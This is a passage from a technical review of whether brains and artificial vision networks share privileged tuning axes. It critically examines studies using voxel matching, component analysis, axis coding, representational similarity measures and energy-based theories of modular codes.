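Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used partial matching to pair the voxels of two people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI responses to photographs. The voxels came from the early visual areas V1, V2 and V3, each divided into a ventral (lower) and a dorsal (upper) half. When the researchers allowed more voxels to go unmatched, the method mostly discarded those that responded inconsistently to repeated photographs, and the match between the remaining voxels improved. They found the same result in a second pair of people.

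They then tested whether the matches were anatomically correct. For each test, they pooled the voxels of two regions in each person, matched the pooled sets between people, and measured precision, the fraction of matched voxels whose partner came from the same region. If the two regions were the same size, random matching would give a precision of 0.5.

The ventral halves of these areas respond to the upper half of the visual field and the dorsal halves to the lower half. The table groups the 15 pairs of regions accordingly.

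| Regions pooled | Number of pairs | Precision, soft matching | Precision, partial soft matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite halves of the visual field | 9 | 0.81 to 0.88 | 0.82 to 0.97 |
| Same half, V1 and V3 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| Same half, neighboring areas | 4 | 0.64 to 0.71 | 0.64 to 0.71 |

Matching separated the upper visual field from the lower one well, but was much worse at separating V1 from V2 or V2 from V3 when both regions covered the same half. Much of the similarity between matched voxels probably comes from responding to the same part of the picture. Location in the visual field is a real shared axis, since a random rotation would mix voxels from all over the field. But neuroscientists have long known that early visual areas contain maps of the visual field, and the result provides little evidence about whether people share tuning for anything else.

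Where partial matching raised precision the most, it also discarded many voxels. For dorsal V2 and ventral V3, precision rose from 0.833 to 0.971, but the method kept only 42% of the voxels. For dorsal V1 and ventral V2, it rose from 0.881 to 0.971 with 71% of the voxels kept. A much simpler method, removing all voxels with reliability below 0.3, did better than partial matching in 8 of the 15 pairs.

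Kapoor and colleagues ran their rotation test only on artificial networks. Running it on voxels within one brain region would be a much better test of whether people share axes for visual features. Ideally, it would compare only voxels that respond to the same part of the picture.

### Selectivities that recur

Another approach is to look for axes that several voxels have in common. Component methods treat each voxel as a mixture of a few underlying response profiles. If D is the matrix of responses, with one row per stimulus and one column per voxel, they look for matrices R and W such that

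D ≈ RW

Each column of R is a component's response to all the stimuli, and W contains the weight of each component in each voxel.

In 2015, Sam Norman-Haignere, Nancy Kanwisher and Josh McDermott used this approach on the responses of ten people to 165 everyday sounds. They found six components, including one selective for speech and another for music. In 2022, Meenakshi Khosla, Apurva Ratan Murty and Kanwisher used a component method on responses to photographs. They found the expected components for faces, places, bodies and words, and an unexpected one for food.

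The data alone can't determine these axes. For any invertible matrix A, RW equals (RA)(A⁻¹W), so infinitely many sets of components fit equally well. Choosing one set requires a further assumption, such as that the numbers are non-negative or that most are close to zero.

The four pictures of bars show how much the assumption can matter. Suppose one voxel's response is 0.8 times "vertical present" plus 0.2 times "horizontal present", and another's is 0.3 times "vertical present" plus 0.7 times "horizontal present". A non-negative method could return the vertical and horizontal profiles as its components, or it could return the two voxels' own profiles, each with a weight of 1 in one voxel and 0 in the other. Both solutions are non-negative and fit perfectly. A preference for sparse responses would favor the vertical and horizontal profiles, while a preference for sparse weights would favor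 the voxels' own profiles.

If the brain also had one voxel that responded only to vertical bars and another that responded only to horizontal bars, assuming non-negativity would be enough to identify the bars as the components. The assumption therefore works best when each component has voxels that respond to almost nothing else.

Non-negativity can also change the tuning that an artificial network develops. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* compared models of MSTd, a brain area that responds to the visual motion caused by moving through the world. Units in models with a non-negativity constraint tended to have a single preferred direction of rotation, as MSTd neurons do, while units in several models without it often had more than one. So when a constrained method finds cleanly tuned components, the constraint may account for some of that clean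 tuning.

Whether finding the same components in different people is evidence of shared axes depends on where the method applies its assumption. Suppose one person's voxels were an exact rotation of another's. Both brains would offer the same set of response profiles, so a method that looked only for sparse profiles in R would find the same components in both. This would show only that the two people share a subspace.

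An assumption about W is more informative, because the weights depend on how tuning is distributed among the voxels. Norman-Haignere and colleagues looked for components whose weights across voxels were as far as possible from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Randomly rotating the voxel axes would mix the weights and make them closer to Gaussian, removing the structure the method relies on. The method's success is therefore evidence that the voxels' axes aren't arbitrary. But the researchers pooled all ten people's voxels before looking for components, so everyone had the same components by construction and could differ only in the weights. Non-negative methods usually constrain both R and W, so they are somewhere in between.

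Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, trained networks with random starting weights to predict voxel responses from photographs, without using factorization or category labels. Some units in the trained networks became detectors of faces or words. This makes it less likely that the familiar categories are artifacts of component methods, although the design of the networks could also favor such units.

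### A preferred axis isn't necessarily a shared one

Neuroscientists also use "axis" for something else. In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao found that the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques are close to a linear function of a face's features. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, write this as

r = c · f

where r is the neuron's response, f is a list of the stimulus's features and c is the neuron's preferred axis. This axis is a direction in a space with one dimension per feature, whereas a native axis is a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron.

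Axis coding, in which each neuron's response changes linearly along a preferred axis, is not evidence that different brains share axes. A weighted sum of linear functions is also linear, so if every neuron in a population has a preferred axis, every neuron in a rotated version of that population has one too. Researchers could find axis coding in every monkey they tested even if each monkey's preferred axes were random. To show that the monkeys share axes, they have to compare the directions of the axes across monkeys.

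Shi and colleagues did this for cells in two face patches, small regions of IT cortex that respond strongly to faces. They showed three monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, and used an artificial network to describe each picture with 60 features. When they fitted each cell's axis to its responses to objects, the axes all pointed roughly toward the part of the space where faces lie, with a standard deviation of 37 degrees in the two main dimensions. When they fitted the axes to responses to faces, the axes pointed in much more varied directions, with a standard deviation of 82 degrees. These figures come from one patch in one monkey, but the other recordings showed a similar pattern.

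The axis that separates faces from objects therefore recurs in many cells and in more than one monkey, partly because the researchers located the patches by their responses to faces. The axes that distinguish one face from another have no common direction. Two monkeys could still have the same diverse set of these axes, so the lack of a common direction doesn't show that they are arbitrary.

In the same experiment, 62% of the cells in the main recording reversed their tuning in those two dimensions about 100 milliseconds after a face appeared. The reversal took less than 20 milliseconds. A tuning curve averaged over the whole response mixes the codes from before and after the reversal, so whether two neurons match can depend on when researchers measure them.

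In people, preferred axes also seem to cluster around a few directions. In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded from electrodes in 14 patients who viewed 500 pictures of objects. Each electrode channel measured the combined activity of a local population of neurons. In the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain, 85 of the 201 channels that responded to pictures showed axis coding. Of these, 60% had axes that aligned best with a dimension running from natural to artificial objects, 28% with one for animacy, and 12% with one running from spiky to stubby shapes. The spiky-to-stubby dimension was less prominent than in earlier work on monkeys.

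These percentages add up to 100, so they show which of three dimensions was closest to each channel's axis, but not how close it was. The pictures also varied most along those dimensions, which makes some alignment likely. Because Cao and colleagues pooled all the patients' channels, the counts don't show whether each patient had the same mixture of axes.

Earlier in the visual system, the axes seem to vary more from neuron to neuron. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded from neurons in macaque V1 and in V4, an intermediate visual area. They trained a model of each neuron and used it to predict responses to 1.2 million images. Many neurons had one feature that excited them and another that suppressed them, and their activity changed roughly linearly between the two. Features that strongly or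 weakly activated one neuron also tended to affect others in the same area. This suggests that neurons in an area are tuned to a common set of features, but the study did not determine whether the many axes in V4 reduce to a smaller shared set.

*Distinct attentional characteristics of neurons with visual feature coding* found that axis-coding neurons in V4 and two areas of IT cortex have similar representational geometries, but it compared them using RSA, whose results don't change when a representation is rotated.

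### Evidence against shared axes

Some comparisons between people suggest that their brains share geometry more than axes. *Invariant inter subject relational structures in high order human visual cortex* analyzed recordings from 244 electrode contacts in high-level visual areas of 19 patients doing a visual recognition task. The distances between patterns of activity were more consistent between people than either the patterns themselves or a linear code.

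This is what the arbitrary basis hypothesis predicts, but it could also happen if the axes were shared. Doctors place these electrodes according to each patient's medical needs, so contacts in different patients rarely sit at corresponding points. That probably weakens comparisons of individual contacts more than comparisons of distances.

Neurons outside the sensory areas pose a more serious challenge. If brains contained distinct types of cell, each tuned to its own combination of variables, researchers could look for the same types in every individual. In *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, Kaufman, Benna and colleagues distinguish this categorical mixed selectivity from the category-free kind, in which neurons combine variables without falling into groups.

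Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, looked for such groups in 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The mice had to turn a wheel to move a picture to the center of a screen. For each of 13,733 neurons, the researchers estimated how strongly its activity depended on eight variables, including the picture's position and contrast, the mouse's choice, and its whisker movements. This gave each neuron a profile of eight numbers.

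They used a clustering algorithm to group neurons with similar profiles and measured how well separated the groups were. Such an algorithm finds groups even in data with no real clusters, so they compared the result with random profiles drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and the same correlations between variables. They counted a region as categorical only if its groups were clearly better separated than the random ones, and they ignored groups dominated by neurons from a single recording session.

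Only three regions passed: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex, and part of the primary touch area. Neurons formed less distinct groups in regions further from the senses (rank correlation −0.63). Even in visual cortex, the groups depended on whisker movements and the mouse's choice as well as visual contrast. Stefano Fusi, a co-senior author of the study, calls specialized neurons "the exceptions" in *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, the Zuckerman Institute's announcement of the 2026 version in Nature.

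If the neurons' profiles were random draws from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero, rotating the population would produce another set of draws from the same distribution. The rotated neurons would be statistically indistinguishable from the real ones, and two such brains would on average match equally well before and after a rotation, as the arbitrary basis hypothesis predicts in its strongest form.

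Posani and colleagues' test detects only clusters, so it didn't show that real profiles are like this. Neurons tuned to evenly spaced angles form no clusters, but a random rotation would still destroy their narrow tuning. Noise could also hide real groups, since the model behind the profiles explained only 16% of the variance in the average neuron's activity. And because the eight variables describe a single task, neurons that look like generalists in this task could form groups in a richer one.

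Even so, the result makes close matches between individuals less likely in higher cortex than in sensory cortex. It also limits what fMRI can show. When Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from all the regions that had no clusters of their own, clear clusters appeared, because different regions emphasize different variables. fMRI averages over many neurons, so it would pick up these differences between regions, which could recur in every individual even if the neurons within each region combined the variables at random.

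## Do artificial networks and brains share axes?

Khosla and colleagues reported that artificial networks and brains share axes, provided the network learns from the kind of input that the brain system processes. This would not follow from networks sharing axes with one another and brains sharing axes with other brains. Their axis measures also distinguished models that fit the brain about equally well on standard measures. Their abstract gives no scores for either result, so the case depends on more detailed studies of the same question.

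### Four networks and three visual streams

Neuroscientists divide high-level human visual cortex into three pathways, or streams. The ventral stream supports object recognition, the dorsal stream guides actions, and the lateral stream processes motion and social information. Yet networks trained only to recognize objects predict responses in all three streams about equally well. Khosla and Williams suspected that regression was too flexible to reveal differences between the streams, since it can combine a network's units in any proportions to match a voxel's responses.

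Khosla and Williams tested this on the Natural Scenes Dataset, using 1,000 photographs that four people had each seen three times. The four networks had all learned to classify ImageNet photographs. AlexNet and ResNet50 are convolutional, ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, and the fourth is a hybrid that feeds the intermediate output of a ResNet50 into a transformer. They compared each network's last layer before the output with the voxels of each stream, first by ridge regression and then by soft matching.

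Regression scores hardly differed between networks or between streams, but soft-matching scores did. The convolutional networks matched the ventral stream better than the two networks with transformers did, and all four networks matched the ventral stream better than they matched the other streams.

These differences in raw matching scores can arise without shared axes. Pairing units one to one is a special case of rotation, so the one-to-one distance between two sets of responses can't be smaller than their Procrustes distance. A network whose geometry is closer to the brain's is therefore more likely to score high on matching, even if its axes are arbitrary. Khosla and Williams rotated networks when comparing them with other networks, and the comparison with brains needs the same control. If the convolutional networks kept their advantage after a random rotation, geometry would be enough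 to explain it.

The layers also differ in format. In AlexNet and ResNet50, the last layer before the output contains ReLU outputs or averages of them, which are never negative. The corresponding layer in a vision transformer takes its values from the residual stream, where single units have no special role in the architecture. Soft matching results may partly reflect this difference.

Robinson and Bonner's work on transformers is better evidence that a network's units line up with signals in the brain, because it included a rotated baseline. However, each prediction could draw on several units.

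*Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing* (2023) compared variational autoencoders (VAEs) with single neurons in the motion-sensitive brain area MT. A VAE compresses its input into a set of variables, called latents, and reconstructs the input from them. Hierarchical and simpler autoencoders predicted the neurons' responses about equally well. But when the study estimated how much each prediction depended on each of 420 latents, individual neurons depended on fewer latents in the hierarchical VAEs. Regression scores alone would not have revealed this difference, because rotating the latents would spread each neuron's dependence over many of them without removing any information. The result doesn't show that individual neurons correspond to individual latents, because a neuron that depends equally on three latents also counts as having a sparse relationship to the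 model.

### Comparing components instead of units

In *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) used non-negative factorization to split each stream's responses into components, rather than pairing voxels with units. They used a Bayesian version with a prior that makes small values more likely than large ones in both the components' responses and their voxel weights, which encourages sparse components. They ran the procedure 50 times for each of four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, extracting 20 components each time, because random sampling makes the results vary slightly between runs.

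They then examined the components that were most consistent across people, and asked online raters how prominent faces, food and other things were in each photograph. The ventral stream had components for faces, bodies, scenes, food and text, whose responses correlated with the ratings at 0.44 to 0.80. The lateral stream had components for implied motion, group interactions, hand actions, scenes and spaces within reach (0.30 to 0.66). The dorsal stream had only two such components, for scenes (0.39) and implied motion (0.43).

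To compare a brain with a network, Marvi and colleagues factorized the network's activity in the same way and calculated a score they call Sparse Component Alignment (SCA). For every pair of photographs, they recorded a 1 if both produced their highest response in the same component, and a 0 otherwise. They averaged these values over the 50 repetitions, then correlated the brain's values with the network's.

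Suppose the images are two photographs each of faces, scenes and food, and the brain has one component for each category. Of the 15 pairs of photographs, the three from the same category get a 1. If the network has one component for faces and another for both scenes and food, the four pairs of a scene and a food photograph also get a 1, and SCA is 0.53. In simulations, rotating a system lowered its SCA score with the original, but their RSA similarity stayed high.

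The table gives the scores for AlexNet. The other trained networks showed a similar pattern.

| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| Linear regression, untrained AlexNet | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| RSA | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| SCA | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

The dorsal stream scores highest on regression, but on SCA the ventral stream scores much higher than the other two, which are close to the level of an untrained network. Marvi and colleagues conclude that the networks share axes of tuning with the ventral stream, and that standard measures don't detect this because they are insensitive to rotation.

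The RSA scores don't fit that explanation well, because RSA also ranks the ventral stream first. The ventral stream leads the lateral stream by 0.125 under RSA and 0.140 under SCA, and it leads the dorsal stream by 0.148 under RSA and 0.129 under SCA. The two measures differ more in relative terms, since the ventral score is 4.0 times the lateral score under SCA but only 1.6 times under RSA. SCA makes the preference for the ventral stream look more exclusive, but a measure can detect that preference without being sensitive to axes.

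Marvi and colleagues got a weaker result when they tested for shared axes more directly, by matching the components of networks and brains one to one. The similarity was modest in all three streams. SCA can be higher because it uses only the strongest component for each photograph, and two components can be strongest for the same photographs but respond quite differently to the others. The networks thus group photographs somewhat as the ventral stream does, but there is less evidence that the components that produce those groups have the same tuning.

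### Treating a model as another animal

Researchers usually rely on judgment to decide how much freedom a mapping between a model and a brain should have. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) proposed basing this decision on how one animal's responses map to another's. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that predicts one subject's responses from another's as accurately as possible. This class would contain only permutations if animals differed only in the numbering of their neurons, but it would have to include rotations if their axes were arbitrary.

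Searching through every possible class is impractical, so Thobani and colleagues compared several familiar mappings on accuracy and specificity. A mapping is specific if it makes the same brain area look similar in different subjects and different areas look dissimilar. They calculated specificity as

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average dissimilarity between responses from the same area in different subjects, and b is the average dissimilarity between responses from different areas.

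They began with simulated animals, which were copies of an AlexNet trained without labels from different random starting points. In place of ReLU, these networks used softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth function whose output is always positive, followed by noise resembling that of neurons. Before the nonlinearity, the copies' responses in each layer were close to linearly related. After it, linear regression worked only moderately well in the middle layers. Thobani and colleagues therefore inverted the softplus, fitted a linear map B, and applied the softplus again:

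Ŷ = softplus(softplus⁻¹(X) B)

The formula predicted one copy from another considerably better than linear regression did, and soft matching was the least accurate. A seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns did little better than the formula, which suggests that the formula's accuracy was near the maximum possible. The formula was also more specific than either regression or soft matching.

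The formula treats the native axes as special because softplus acts on each unit separately and has no inverse for the negative values that rotated responses can take. But the linear map in the middle can mix the units freely, so the formula doesn't assume that a unit in one copy has a counterpart in another. Its success therefore supports the architectural claim about privileged axes but not the convergence claim.

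Results from real brains were broadly similar. Thobani and colleagues used recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice that viewed 118 stimuli. Soft matching was again the least accurate, regression was better, and an approximate version of the softplus method was best. In the human fMRI data, ridge regression was the most accurate and the most specific. Restricting regression to sparse weights made it worse on both criteria.

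Soft matching's lower accuracy isn't surprising, because it predicts each unit with one particular weighted sum of the other subject's units. Regression looks for the best weighted sum, which can't do worse if there are enough data to find it. In real recordings, regression can also average out noise across similar voxels, and a neuron's counterpart may be missing from the sample. Missing counterparts are a less likely explanation in the simulations, where the researchers had access to every unit at the center of the image.

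The result on specificity is more surprising, because neuroscientists have generally expected strict mappings to be better at telling areas apart. The result is partly due to the formula for specificity. Suppose a strict measure gives dissimilarities of 0.7 within an area and 0.9 between areas, and a flexible one gives 0.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.2 in both cases, but the strict measure's specificity is 0.22 and the flexible one's is 0.50. This effect of the formula may help explain why *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* ranked soft matching above linear predictivity on a similar test.

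Thobani and colleagues' second check avoids this problem because it correlates dissimilarity with distance in the hierarchy of layers or visual areas, and adding a constant to every dissimilarity doesn't change a correlation. Soft matching still did worse than regression. In the simulated networks, for example, it scored layers 2 and 3 as dissimilar even compared with layers 2 and 4.

These results don't mean that axes are arbitrary, and Thobani and colleagues don't claim they do. They suggest that the best mapping might mix units only within certain subspaces, which would make it stricter than regression but more flexible than soft matching. Li and colleagues' finding that small groups of units correspond across image classifiers is consistent with this, but nobody has yet estimated such a mapping for brains.

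### How well should a model match a brain?

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should match a brain as well as another brain does. For any chosen measure, researchers calculate the distances between every pair of subjects and between the model and each subject. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances aren't systematically larger. A complete model of the brain would also have to pass a comparable test of behavior.

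Under this standard, a model needs to share a brain's axes only to the extent that brains share them with one another, and that extent is uncertain. A low unit-level score therefore isn't necessarily a failure. A soft matching score of 0.3 between a model and each brain is nearly as high as it needs to be if two brains score 0.32 with each other, but poor if they score 0.6. If brains had completely arbitrary axes, a model with arbitrary axes could also meet the standard.

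Incomplete recordings can make the test too easy, as Feather and colleagues acknowledge. This especially affects measures that match units, because most neurons recorded in one animal may have no recorded counterpart in another, even if both brains contain the same kinds of neuron. Researchers can measure every unit of a model, so if the model had all the same kinds of unit, every recorded neuron would have a counterpart in it. Semi-matching from the recorded neurons would then make the model look closer to each animal than the animals are to one another. Using a random sample of model units, no larger than the number of recorded neurons, would make the comparison fairer.

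Having few subjects is another problem, because the model passes the statistical part of the test if the difference isn't significant. With three subjects and a symmetric measure, there are three distances of each kind. Even if all three of the model's distances are larger than all three of the others, a two-sided rank-sum test gives p = 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only the second condition could then rule the model out.

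*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) applied the brain-to-brain standard to 47 image and video models, using fMRI responses from ten people who watched three-second videos. With linear predictivity, the best models reached or exceeded the brain-to-brain score in almost every visual region. With RSA, they showed no similar sign of reaching that limit. How well models match brains therefore depends on the measure, even before researchers consider axes.

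### Does separating models better make a measure more correct?

Khosla and Williams, like Marvi and colleagues, favor their measures partly because those measures reveal differences that regression misses. This is an advantage only if the differences are relevant to the brain. Counting units would perfectly separate AlexNet from ResNet50, but it wouldn't measure how brain-like they are. Khosla and Williams also note that their soft matching results agree with the usual view that object-recognition networks resemble the ventral stream. If that agreement is a reason to trust soft matching, it would be circular to treat the results as independent evidence for the view.

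Thobani and colleagues reanalyzed Khosla and Williams's four networks with ridge regression in both directions, predicting the brain from the model and the model from the brain. This separated the networks more strongly than soft matching did. They argue that researchers should use both directions because either of two animals can be used to predict the other. Predicting the model from the brain penalizes a model for features that the brain lacks, whereas ordinary regression, which only predicts the brain from the model, does not. It can also penalize a model for features that the brain has but the electrodes missed, and Thobani and colleagues mention sampling as a possible limitation.

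Two-way regression doesn't always help as much. In the mouse data, soft matching separated models better when predicting the brain, regression did better when predicting the models, and the methods were roughly equal when the two directions were averaged. Höfling and colleagues separated tied models using only RSA. They measured how similar each brain region was to all the others, then checked whether a model showed the same pattern of similarities to those regions. The patterns were stable across people, but even the top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. A measure can therefore get better at separating models without becoming sensitive to axes.

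In *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed a better criterion, that a measure should detect changes that affect what a network does and ignore changes that don't. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, uses outputs and known differences in training as its ground truth.

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo and colleagues tested similarity measures against behavior using 19 vision models and 20 image datasets. They used d′, the difference between two group averages relative to the spread within the groups, to score how well each measure separated architectures. Soft matching did best, with an average d′ of 1.61. The best behavioral measure reached only 0.61, so most of what soft matching detected had little effect on behavior.

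Behavior and Procrustes distance both distinguished trained from untrained networks much better than linear predictivity did (d′ was 3.73 for Procrustes distance and 0.55 for linear predictivity). Procrustes scores also had the highest correlation with behavioral similarity (0.70), followed by CKA (0.66), RSA (0.53) and linear predictivity (0.30).

This makes it doubtful that the convolutional networks' advantage under soft matching reflects anything important for behavior. But the experiment was poorly suited to showing that axes matter, because Bo and colleagues obtained each network's behavior by training a linear layer on all of its units, and such a layer can compensate for any rotation. Rotating a network would therefore lower its soft matching scores with little or no effect on its behavior. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that reading behavior from a sparse set of units could give different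 results, and that the tuning of single units would then become crucial.

Models can also differ internally while behaving the same way. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that very similar representations reliably gave similar accuracy, but dissimilar ones often did too. A measure that separates two models with the same behavior may therefore be detecting a real difference in how they work.

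Testing a model's predictions on new stimuli is a stricter check of such a difference. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared a ResNet-50 with a robust version, trained to resist small image changes designed to fool it. Regressions from the two networks predicted the responses of sites in monkey IT cortex to natural images almost equally well. The regression for each site defines an encoding axis, the direction in the network's activation space along which the predicted response increases. They synthesized images at successive steps along this axis and showed them to the same monkey the next day. Images made with the robust network changed the neurons' firing reliably and by predictable amounts, while images made with the ordinary network controlled firing much less effectively.

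The robust network's predictions held up in a new experiment, which is a good reason to prefer it as a model of those neurons. But the result isn't evidence of shared native axes, because an encoding axis is a weighted sum of units, so a rotated copy of the network would produce the same images. Researchers could adapt the experiment by choosing a unit that closely matches a neuron and synthesizing images to drive that unit alone. If these images controlled the neuron better than images made for the neuron's best match among randomly rotated units, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared axis than any of the matching scores so far.

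## What makes some axes better than others for a network?

If the same axes recur in separately trained networks, something must favor them over rotated alternatives. The most basic candidate is the nonlinearity that most layers apply to each unit separately. It makes the axes of individual units different from all others, but this difference alone doesn't show that those axes are better for the network.

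### How a nonlinearity breaks the symmetry

As the earlier two-layer example showed, no axis is special in a purely linear layer. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out how freely the axes can change under different nonlinearities. For each nonlinearity σ, they looked for every invertible matrix A that has a counterpart B such that

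σ(Ax) = Bσ(x)

for all x. If B exists, the next layer can compensate for A by undoing B. A ReLU, as noted earlier, allows only renumbering and positive rescaling. A leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them, leaves no more freedom than an ordinary one, however slight the shrinking.

Godfrey and colleagues then transformed the inputs to one layer of ReLUs in an image classifier, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Randomly rotating the inputs reduced accuracy much more than randomly renumbering and rescaling them. This comparison shows that the damage comes from the rotation and not just from altering and freezing a layer. Brown and colleagues' similar experiment did not include it.

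The nonlinearity also affects whether units are easier to interpret than other directions. In a standard ResNet-50, rotating the output of a block of layers reduced the number of units that detected a recognizable concept, as Bau and colleagues had found in AlexNet. When Godfrey and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at that output, rotation no longer reduced the number, but this network had far fewer such units even before rotation.

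Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, made a more controlled comparison, using autoencoders in which only the nonlinearity could favor particular axes. One version applied tanh, an S-shaped function, to each unit separately. The other applied it to the length of the whole activity vector and left the vector's direction unchanged:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x/‖x‖

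The two functions are identical along the native axes, but the second treats every direction alike. Activity tended to form clusters around the native axes only with the first function. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) had already found that rotating the directions that the nonlinearity singles out moves the clusters with them.

This is good evidence that a nonlinearity can cause activity to line up with the units. It also means that networks could share some structure simply because they use the same kind of nonlinearity, whether or not the structure helps them. In Bird's preliminary results, clustering was associated with less accurate reconstruction of the input.

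### Do networks perform better with the shared axes?

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested directly whether privileged axes improve performance. They trained 180 networks (100 AlexNets and 80 smaller networks called MyrtleCNNs) for 20 epochs to classify CIFAR-10 images. An additional training objective pushed up or down the soft matching score between a layer and the same layer of a reference network.

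For every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference classified images more accurately than those pushed away from it (p < 0.0001), and the gap was wider in deeper layers. The tests' degrees of freedom imply that each comparison used 20 networks.

The abstract doesn't give the size of the gap. It also doesn't give the accuracy of networks trained without either push, so the result doesn't show that pushing networks towards the reference's axes helps. Ordinary networks might do just as well as those pushed towards the reference, in which case the whole gap would exist because pushing networks away harms them.

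A baseline wouldn't show whether the axes cause the gap, though, because soft matching depends on geometry as well as axes. A network pushed towards a trained reference also learns some of the reference's geometry, which could help it classify images. A network pushed away can lower its soft-matching score by rotating its axes or by failing to represent useful information. The gap could therefore appear even if axes made no difference, and it could be widest in the deeper layers, which have the most information about the categories.

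A better control would be to push some networks towards a randomly rotated copy of the reference layer, which has the same geometry but different axes. If these networks did worse than those pushed towards the original, the difference would be due to the axes. The current experiment shows only that avoiding a trained network's units is worse than imitating them, which is weak evidence for Srivastava and colleagues' hypothesis.

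### Which axes are cheapest?

Some axes may also be better because they take fewer resources to use. Khosla and colleagues reported that the privileged axes of brains and convolutional networks require fewer active neurons, minimize downstream wiring, and improve generalization under biologically realistic constraints. They don't state in the abstract how large these advantages are or what the constraints were.

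The bar network shows how the choice of axes can reduce activity and wiring. Over the four pictures, the original units are active four times in total, and the units rotated by 45 degrees are active five times. A downstream neuron that detects vertical bars needs one connection to the original network but two to the rotated one, while a neuron that measures the total amount of bar needs two connections to the original network but one to the rotated one. The axes that need the least wiring are therefore those that match the quantities later stages use.

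Rotation doesn't change the total squared activity, a common measure of energy use. But neurons can't fire at negative rates, and the lowest response of rotated unit 1 is −0.71, so it needs a baseline of 0.71 added to all its responses. This raises the average squared activity per picture from 1 to 1.5.

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that the network represents several independent factors, such as the presence of each bar, and that each factor has variance σ² and ranges from −a to a around its mean. Each unit's response is a weighted sum of the factors plus a baseline just large enough to prevent negative responses. If M_jk is the weight of factor k in unit j, and C is the total variance of all the units, the average energy is

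(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σ_j Σ_{k≠l} |M_jk| |M_jl|

The first term is the same for every code with total variance C. The second is a penalty for mixing factors, which is zero only if no unit responds to more than one factor. In the bar example, a is 0.5, and the second term is 0 for the original units and 0.5 for the rotated ones. In the code with the smallest sum, each unit therefore responds to at most one factor.

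Whittington and colleagues trained linear networks on mixtures of six independent factors. Units specialized in single factors only when the networks had non-negative activity and penalties on both activity and weights. In deeper ReLU networks whose inputs were a nonlinear function of the factors, units in the early layers responded to several factors, while those in later layers specialized in single factors.

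### When mixing is cheaper

Factors in the real world are rarely independent. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) showed that modularity doesn't require independence and depends most on whether the factors reach their extreme values together.

For two uncorrelated factors, let b₁ and b₂ be the baselines that two separate units need, and b the baseline of a unit that combines them with the same weights. Mixing saves energy if

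b² < b₁² + b₂²

If both factors can push the mixed unit to its minimum at the same time, b equals b₁ + b₂, and mixing always has a higher penalty than keeping the factors separate. If they can't, b can be small enough for mixing to have a lower penalty.

Suppose that each picture contains only one of two possible bars, either lighter (+1) or darker (−1) than a gray background. The brightnesses of the two bars are uncorrelated but never extreme together. If each unit encodes one bar, it needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from going negative. If the units' axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each needs a baseline of only 0.71.

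| Pictures | Energy, one unit per bar | Energy, rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar, horizontal bar, cross, blank | 1 | 1.5 |
| One bar, lighter or darker than the background | 3 | 2 |

In the second set of pictures, mixed axes have a lower penalty. A 45-degree rotation has a lower penalty than any smaller one, so two networks that minimized this penalty could end up with the same mixed units. The same cause can therefore produce both mixed selectivity and privileged axes.

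The full condition also depends on correlations between factors. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing one data point changed the best code from separate units to mixed ones. They also trained ReLU networks to output which region of an image contained a lit pixel and the pixel's position within that region. Removing combinations of extreme values made the units much more mixed, but removing combinations along the diagonal didn't. The theory was therefore useful for predicting the behavior of these nonlinear networks, although its proofs cover only linear codes.

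### A gap in the energy argument

The restriction to linear codes is important. Whittington and colleagues omitted it from the published version of a second theorem, and in a later correction they gave a counterexample with two independent factors and four units. They rotated the factors by 45 degrees and gave each rotated factor two units, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. Every unit in this code responds to both factors, but the code uses less energy than the best linear code with equally large output weights (2/3 compared with 4/3) because no unit needs a baseline.

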